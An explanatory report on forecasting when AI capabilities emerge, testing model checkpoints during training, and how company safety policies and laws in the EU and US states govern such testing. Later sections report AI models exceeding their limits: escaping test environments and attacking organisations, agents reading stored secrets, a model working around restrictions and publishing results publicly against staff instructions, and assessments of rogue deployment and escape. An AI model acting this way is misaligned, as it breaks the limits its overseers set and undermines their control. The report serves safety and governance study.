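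*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) explains that loss falls along a very regular curve as developers increase computation, data and model size together. The curve holds over several orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate a huge model's loss from much smaller models before paying to train it.

Individual skills improve less predictably than overall performance. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters correctly added three-digit numbers less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the seasonal average.

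A skill can improve a lot while barely changing the average loss, because it accounts for so little of the text. Suppose the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000. If the model learns to add, raising its probability for the right token from 10% to 90%, the loss on those tokens falls by 2.2, but the overall loss falls by only 0.000022, too little to notice on the loss curve.

A developer also can't learn from the loss which skills to look for. Ganguli and colleagues note that a whole area of competence can remain unknown until someone happens to type the right input. Similarly, Anthropic saw early signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable, but it doesn't seem to have learned from them how well the model could hack.

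### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper lists more than twenty examples in which models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. By definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' scores.

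GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and OpenAI suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, later beat chance without the redesign OpenAI had proposed. GPT-3's failure therefore did not mean that later models with a similar design would fail too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If an answer counts only when every part is right, as with GPT-3's step-by-step arithmetic, the probabilities of getting each part right multiply. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes a 50-step task with probability p^50, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises its success rate from about 0.5% to about 61%.

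| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

A model whose accuracy on each step improves from 90% to 99% goes from almost never finishing a 50-step task to finishing it more often than not. If a tester gave the weaker model 100 such tasks, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. A tester who counted correct steps would see a score of about 90% and have good reason to worry. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them, so a real agent could do better or worse.

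Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 and related models. Performance on four-digit addition seemed to jump when they counted only perfect answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the errors in the same answers. When they wrote more test questions, they found that even the smallest model answered a few perfectly. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other crediting only the model's top choice. They also created jumps in image models by choosing a suitable pass mark.

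Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to pick an option. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that those tasks are also scored as all-or-nothing, and that the jumps in one Google model family disappeared when they used the model's probabilities instead.

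That reply doesn't hold in every case. When Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored two popular multiple-choice tests by the probability of the correct answer, they still found jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the jumps disappear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues never said that real jumps were impossible.

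*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests a sensible standard. A claimed jump in capability is more convincing if it still appears when researchers change the scoring rule, change the prompt, and examine easy and hard questions separately, and if they can find a new mechanism inside the model.

For a developer worried about a dangerous skill, the dispute matters less than it might seem. Because an attack either works or doesn't, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, and both sides agree that it can rise very quickly. The practical lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is to measure partial progress too. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average but would have scored zero if only finished attacks counted.

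Researchers can also measure very low success rates directly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that keeps sampling answers so that researchers can measure a success rate far below 1%. They can then extend the trend to larger models. This is practical when a computer can mark the answers, but not when an expert such as a virologist has to read them.

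### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast skills that a model doesn't yet show. Their paper, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, uses the fact that fine-tuning on examples of a task brings out the skill in weaker models, and that more examples bring it out in weaker models still. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model, on different amounts of data and fitted the curve

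E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of examples, E(D) is the pre-training loss at which the skill first appears, and the other letters are constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt forecasts when the skill will appear without fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

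The forecasts for all four tests were within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers then removed the strongest checkpoints to test how far ahead they could forecast.

| Test | Reach, in multiples of training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) | 1.9 |

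These are the best cases. On GSM8K, one forecast from a point within that range narrowly failed.

An error of 0.1 can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems once its loss fell by another 0.15. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, compared with 70 billion in the largest LLaMA 2 model. At that scale, an error of 0.1 could be the difference between one model and another nearly three times its size. Nobody has checked this forecast, because that would require training the larger model.

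The method may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and this would seriously limit its use for predicting hacking ability. Forecasting is much easier once models have begun to show a skill. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted performance on tasks where this had happened from models trained with a thousandth of the computation.

### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

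Scores on ordinary tests contain a lot of information about performance on harder ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in these scores. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself. The other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming.

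They used these numbers to predict the score on a harder test:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)))

The S values describe the model, and the other letters describe the test. This is the same S-shaped curve from educational testing, but with three abilities instead of one.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. Several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed a smooth but steep curve, which looks like a jump if one plots only five models. The forecasts were much more accurate than ones based on training computation alone. The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and found that September that they worked well on 20 models released since. For agents, they used the scores of weaker models to predict GPT-4's overall scores on two sets of tasks.

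This is encouraging, but the forecast needs the new model's own scores on the easier tests, so a company can't make it before training begins. A company might be able to use a checkpoint's scores on the easier tests to estimate its score on a harder one, provided the checkpoint resembles the finished models used to fit the curve. If answers to the easier tests have leaked into the training data, the forecast will be too high. Two years later, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) still describes forecasts of skills as much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

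### Timing within one training run

A good forecast for models in general can still be wrong about a particular training run, because when a capability appears depends partly on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, larger Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence earlier on average, but some of the smallest never learned it. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it.

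In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (September 2026), Howe reported a way to predict when a skill will emerge in each training run. Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for a component that looks back at the previous token. Models need this component before they can learn to continue repeated patterns. The models gained this skill in almost the same order as they had formed the component, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run.

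Howe then tried to make the rule fail by training models that had another use for the component but couldn't learn the skill. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten cases, while a stricter rule that also drew on other parts of the mechanism gave none. Howe limits the claim to small models and to skills with known precursors. To get a similar warning about exploit-writing, researchers would first have to find out what a model learns just before it.

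### Forecasting rare behaviour

To see a one-in-a-million behaviour by ordinary testing, a developer needs about three million sessions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each query. Instead of recording whether a single answer was harmful, they estimated the probability p that the query would produce a harmful answer, even if p was tiny. They then converted it to ψ = −log(−log p) and fitted a straight line to the ten riskiest queries:

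log(1/n) = aψ + b

For a given n, the line gives the level of risk that only one query in n exceeds.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a one-in-a-million (1 in 10⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one-in-10,000 (1 in 10⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third for every tenfold increase in queries, it reaches about 1.8 for the riskiest query in 100,000, which would then have about a 1.7% chance of a harmful answer. A test with 1,000 queries might well have produced no harmful answers.

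Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast whether Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the settings they tested, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An underestimate could lead a company to release a model it shouldn't.

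The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, but a popular service receives billions a day. The test queries also came from the same source as the later ones. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, and the study didn't test that.

Most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful text, which takes little compute. Checking for any harmful answer requires many samples per query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers and then correcting for how much the steering raised their probability.

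A developer could use either method on a checkpoint to predict what it would do with more users, but further training could make the prediction obsolete.

### Skills that prompts don't yet reveal

A forecast can also start from an underestimate if a checkpoint has a skill that the test doesn't show. The image generator in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* had such a skill. One version was trained on images of large red, large blue and small red circles. When asked for a small blue circle, an early checkpoint tended to draw something closer to one of the combinations it had seen. A tester would naturally have concluded that the model could only imitate its examples.

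The researchers divide learning into two stages. The model first becomes able to produce the right image, and later learns to produce it in response to an ordinary request. They hypothesize that generative models in general learn this way.

Some indirect evidence suggests that ordinary prompts can miss skills in language models too. GPT-3 could do arithmetic that a plain question didn't reveal, and Snell's weak checkpoints showed new skills after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. But Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning exposes an existing skill or speeds up the learning of a new one. The image experiments were also much simpler. The pictures were 32 pixels wide and varied in only a few ways, so the researchers knew exactly which adjustment to try. Nobody knows this for a large language model. The warning about relying on ordinary prompts probably still applies, but developers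 can't use the image experiments to work out how many skills those prompts miss in a language model, or for how long.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Epoch AI reports separate hacking results for an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for the later version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend in hacking skill. The April version was about seven months ahead.

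Anyone who judged the model by the early checkpoint would therefore have underestimated it by roughly four months of progress. Both estimates have wide ranges, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from the choice of tests, because the two versions didn't take all the same ones. Epoch AI used the early version's result on a Microsoft test of cyber defence, but the April version's result on ExploitBench.

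The early result was still useful, because a checkpoint that matches one of the best hacking models available is a strong warning about the finished model. The only mistake would have been to treat the checkpoint's score as the final one.

### What tests before post-training can't see

A checkpoint from pre-training is a base model, which may not follow instructions or use tools well. This probably held back the GPT-4 base model in METR's agent tests. A low score from a base model can therefore mean that it lacks the skill being tested or that it doesn't follow instructions or use tools well enough to show it.

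Knowing how much computation went into training doesn't solve the problem, because post-training can change scores greatly without more pre-training. According to *Prescriptive Scaling*, this helps explain why models that used similar amounts of computation can differ so much. A developer can briefly post-train a checkpoint before testing it, but this may not match what months of work on the final version will achieve.

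Tests before post-training are even less informative about propensity, because post-training teaches a model when to refuse and how hard to pursue a task. Tests on the base model couldn't have shown whether Mythos Preview would get around restrictions to finish its work. Results from tests during post-training can also go out of date as training continues. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's serious incidents involved versions that Anthropic later trained further.

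Outsiders can learn little about how skills develop during training. Anthropic takes snapshots of its models at various points, but the results in the Mythos Preview system card come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. Readers can't use those results to work out when the model learned to write exploits.

### The cost of testing many checkpoints

There seems to be no published figure for what a leading developer spends on testing many checkpoints, but three other figures allow a rough estimate. A round of AISI's hacking tests costs about $3,550, extra training to bring out a model's skills costs perhaps 0.01% to 1% as much as the original training, and a virology trial like Anthropic's takes up to 192 hours of biologists' time.

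A developer that tests a model each time its training computation doubles, starting at 1/128 of the total, needs eight tests. It would need 154 tests to cover as many checkpoints as Pythia has.

| Cost | 8 checkpoints | 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | $28,400 | $546,700 |
| Extra training, at 0.01% of the original each | 0.08% of the original | 1.5% of the original |
| Extra training, at 1% of the original each | 8% of the original | 154% of the original |
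| Biologists' time | 1,536 hours | 29,568 hours |

The automated tests are cheap compared with the estimated $50 million in computing used to train GPT-4. Preparing each checkpoint properly could cost far more than testing it. At the higher rate, preparing 154 of them would cost more than training the model. Expert trials are the hardest to repeat, because few people are qualified to take part and anyone who has already done the task would bring that experience to a second trial.

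The Pythia researchers could skip most checkpoints because training had already finished, but a developer watching a model during training has to test them in order. Testing each time the training computation doubles is reasonable given Snell's results, since a forecast that reaches two to four times the current computation would usually extend to the next test. This schedule is less reassuring near the end of training, when one doubling covers half of all the computation and the model is most likely to gain a dangerous skill.

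## When do company policies and laws require testing?

OpenAI's first safety policy, from December 2023, required testing whenever training computation doubled. Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted similar rules in 2023 and 2024. All three have since dropped the fixed numbers, and the laws now in force mostly let developers choose when to test during training.

### The first triggers

In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", even partway through training (Anthropic, 2023). Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so a new algorithm that works as well as doubling the computation counts as a doubling. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

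Anthropic wanted its tests to give early warning, so it aimed to set the warning level where a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of that level at one test would have about four times as much effective compute by the next, which is still less than six. If a model reached the warning level before stronger security was ready, the company would pause training.

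If a model already on sale turned out to be able to pass tests it had earlier failed, the policy also required Anthropic to stop offering it to new customers and to check existing uses for serious risks.

Under the compute trigger, a dangerous skill could appear well before the next test was due. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through general measures such as the loss, which may barely change even when a particular skill improves a great deal.

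Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. In its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

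To compare the compute triggers, suppose effective compute rises a hundredfold after a test. A company that tests at every k-fold rise would run ln 100 / ln k further rounds, rounded down.

| Company | Trigger | Rounds during the rise | Last round at | Share of the final effective compute added after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 6 | 64 times the start | 36% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 3 | 64 times the start | 36% |
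| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 2 | 36 times the start | 64% |

These counts leave out tests on the finished model. They also leave out tests required at regular time intervals, which probably mattered more. Anthropic later estimated that the effective compute of leading models, including gains from post-training, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold rise takes 15 to 16 months, long enough for five rounds of tests at three-month intervals.

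### Anthropic drops its fixed intervals

Anthropic found the three-month interval hard to keep. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of testing in 2024 three days late. The delay was trivial, but the company also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as step-by-step prompting and picking the best of several answers. Hobbyists had been using step-by-step prompting on GPT-3 four years earlier. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

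Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, kept the fourfold trigger but doubled the time interval to six months. The company explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. The policy also dropped the sixfold safety margin, because nobody could yet predict with confidence how large the margin should be.

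The 2024 version treated hacking differently from biology. Anthropic set no level of hacking skill that would automatically require stronger safeguards, and promised only to test for the skill before or after deployment. The company could therefore have discovered a serious hacking skill after release without breaking its policy.

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day Anthropic's staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company has revised it several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, dates from July and has no compute trigger. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some of those it uses internally. It also has to publish an analysis of a single model in two situations:

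- when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from acting against the company's wishes or from automating research

The 30 days start when Anthropic itself makes the determination. If staff started using a model on 1 March and the company made its determination on 1 May, it could publish as late as 31 May, 91 days after internal use began. The policy sets this deadline for publishing an analysis but doesn't set a date for the tests behind it.

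Version 3.4 has four capability thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. It has no threshold for hacking. A jump in an internal model's hacking skill would matter under the 30-day rule only if it added to one of the two risks the rule covers.

Anthropic gave a broader reason for the rewrite than it had in 2024. It argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, describes this as a move away from "hard commitments" and acknowledges that some readers will be upset. Anthropic can still pause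 whenever it thinks it should.

Anthropic tests more than the policy requires. It ran automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and considered trends during training in its final judgement. Expert red-teaming and trials with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran those on an earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the final model. This is a sensible way to fit slow tests into a short schedule, but it relies on the automated tests to detect any important difference between the two versions.

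### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning allowed the company to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A testing rule based on training computation would miss some of those improvements, so OpenAI chose to rely more on automated tests that it could run frequently.

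The new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models at the "High" level of capability, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, adds that High hacking skill probably also triggers safeguards for large-scale internal use, and notes that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the Critical level. OpenAI had to decide much of that in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level.

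OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Covered models go through a set of tests before deployment. During development, risk assessment "may take place", which leaves the decision to OpenAI. The process applies to released models and "in some cases" to models OpenAI uses internally, but for internal models it covers only the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

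OpenAI tightened its training rules after the Hugging Face intrusion and the first results on Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

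Monitoring can catch a model using a dangerous skill, but it doesn't measure skills the model has had no reason to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues for a more general requirement that developers document the safety of any leading model before continuing its reinforcement learning. Its guidelines are early, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn them into firm rules.

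OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different measures for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and monitors them closely in internal use, and protects against misuse when it releases them. The document has no numerical trigger like the old twofold one, which outsiders could use to work out when a test was due.

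Google DeepMind also replaced its numerical testing intervals with a more general promise. In February 2025 it said it intended to regularly test its most powerful models and any model that showed signs of an exceptional jump in ability. The third version of its framework, published in September 2025, requires a safety review before the release of any model that reaches one of the framework's capability thresholds. It also requires a review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

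### How much is left to the company

Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

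Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified, which is one reason developers discover skills late. Stelling and colleagues also found many important decisions, including whether to pause development, qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate". The scores are partly subjective, and they measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. The study came out before Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite.

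Companies also do most of the checking themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the new reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

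### The EU

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold that triggers a notification rather than a test. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, which can be long before the model is finished.

Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce any serious risks. The Act doesn't set a timetable, but signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter tests during development, at trigger points they can define by time, training computation, stage of development or who has access.

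The Code therefore expects testing during training, but each company picks its own trigger points. One company could test each time computation doubles and another each time it rises tenfold, and both could argue that their choice was appropriate. Unlike with a voluntary policy, a regulator can ask them to defend that choice. Signatories usually have to bring in independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests.

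Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. According to an August 2026 report in The Next Web, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

### American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest of these laws on internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and the framework must cover internal deployment, as Stelling and colleagues note. Developers review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose.

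A company that breaks the law, including by failing to follow its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A missed test would be easier to prove against a company that promised to test at every fourfold rise than against one that promised to test "as appropriate", so the law may give companies a reason to keep their wording vague. Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies, so breaking a promise in the main policy may not be punishable.

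New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million. Neither requirement sets a deadline for testing an unfinished model.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028 and can show whether a developer followed its rules. But a developer may train and release several models between audits, so annual audits are a poor way to find a dangerous skill in time.

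### The EU inquiry and the research exemption

The EU rules may soon face their first major test. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, as soon as that month, because both companies' models had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking the two companies how they contain and test their models.

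Some lawyers quoted in that coverage argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. On this reading, a developer could run a dangerous test on an unreleased model without breaking the Act, although other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply.

The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The Hugging Face intrusion had effects in the real world, but OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their models inside such an environment, so an accidental escape may not count as real-world testing.

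The argument for the exemption looks stronger for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release, than it would for any model already on sale when it was tested. For models that do reach the market, the Commission's guidelines count everything from the main pre-training run onwards as part of the same model, which supports the view that the developer's duties extend back into development. If the Commission accepted the broadest version of the exemption, the Code's trigger points during training would have little legal force.

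The dates could cause a further dispute. The incidents the two companies disclosed took place between April and July 2026. The duties on developers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission may therefore find it easier to demand changes to the companies' current testing than to fine them for the earlier incidents.

### The rules in late 2026

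| Rule | Moment of testing | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No fixed point in training. Risk Reports every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for some new models | Company leaders, with outside review in some cases | None in the policy |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Before release. During development, OpenAI decides | An internal safety group advises and company leaders decide | None in the frameworks |
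| Google DeepMind's framework | "Regularly", with reviews before release and before some large-scale internal use | The company | None in the framework |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Before release, and at points in development that the developer chooses | The Commission, and usually independent evaluators | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Assessments reviewed before release or extensive internal use. The developer's framework sets the details | The state, which receives summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
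| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Left to the developer's framework | The state | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Left to the developer, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditors | – |

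## What are the arguments for and against testing earlier?

Most rules now in force let a company decide when to test a model that is still in training. Researchers, including some who worked at AI companies, have called for earlier tests since at least 2023. The main concerns are that these tests might not find enough to justify their cost, and that companies might use them to replace tests of the finished model.

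### Testing throughout training

An early proposal, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), came from 21 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits. It recommended that developers test weaker models before a large training run, use the results to forecast what the new model could do, and then test the new model at regular intervals during the run. If the results were worrying enough, the developer would delay or pause the run. It could then study the cause, change the training method or train a smaller model instead.

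This plan assumes that tests of weaker models partly indicate what stronger ones will do, and that developers will act on the results. The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. Snell's forecasts extended to at most about four times the computation already used, and Shevlane and colleagues themselves warned that some skills appear only at larger scale.

The best evidence that a developer will act is OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and hold back its largest planned run. But OpenAI had just learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so a test result alone might not have been enough. Anthropic has dropped the firm commitment to pause that it made in 2023.

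Shevlane and colleagues also suggested that developers make a pause less painful by not promising customers or investors a release date, and by having other useful work ready for the chips if a training run stops.

### Dangers before release

In January 2025 METR criticised safety policies for concentrating on tests before public release. Car makers crash-test cars before selling them because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also do harm before it leaves the company, because thieves can steal it, staff can misuse it, or it can act against its developer's wishes. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use "at a minimum", and again before release.

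The evidence for these three dangers is uneven. There is little public evidence of misuse by staff, which would be hard for outsiders to discover. The evidence on theft is indirect. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets on the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This shows that OpenAI's internal security had serious gaps, but not that anyone could have taken a model's weights.

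The risk of theft is another reason to test early. A company can end misuse of its public service by withdrawing the model, but stopping a training run doesn't remove the danger of theft, because the weights already exist. Since a test can only show that a model needs better protection, it has to happen early enough for the company to improve its security before the model becomes worth stealing.

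There is much stronger evidence that models may act against their developers' wishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. METR expected the latter to become easier for them within months.

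*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar case. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published it three months after METR's essay. The paper starts from the premise that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, and it describes two dangers. An AI system that does AI research could escape its developer's control, or a small group inside a company could use such systems to gain power without outsiders noticing. The paper's recommendations include testing before internal use and writing a system card for internal deployment.

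Recent cases support the premise that developers have powerful models internally before the public can use them. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its limited release, and the OpenAI model that solved a famous mathematics problem in May 2026 was also internal. The danger of a secret grab for power is still hypothetical.

OpenAI's experience with that mathematics model supports the concern about internal use but weakens the case for the proposed remedy. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model could work on a problem for very long periods and kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. It once published results on a public website after staff had told it to post them only internally. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, built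 new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

Anthropic had missed similar behaviour in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. In both cases internal use was risky, as METR and Apollo Research had argued, but testing beforehand did not reveal the problem. Tests before internal use are probably better at measuring skills, which testers can prompt a model to show, than at finding behaviour that appears only in long sessions of real work.

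### Could early results reassure falsely?

A half-trained model may fail a test that the finished model would pass. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will have a dangerous skill by the end of training. A test halfway through catches 40% of the models that will end up with the skill, and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the finished model will be dangerous is

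P(dangerous | nothing found) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 13%

The result is only slightly reassuring, although a warning from the same test would be conclusive. The early test is therefore worth running if the company also tests the finished model. If it skips the later test, it accepts a 13% risk that it could have reduced.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could lead to too much faith in test results, so they recommend combining tests with monitoring, outside scrutiny and gradual release. That is sensible, but a company in a hurry may still be tempted to treat an early result as final. Former and current staff have accused OpenAI of something close to this.

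### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. One of the article's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

A member of OpenAI's testing team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been squeezed and that this was "not the best way to do it". A company spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future. Even the critics had expected the model to pass, so their complaint was about the process, not a dangerous skill that the tests had missed.

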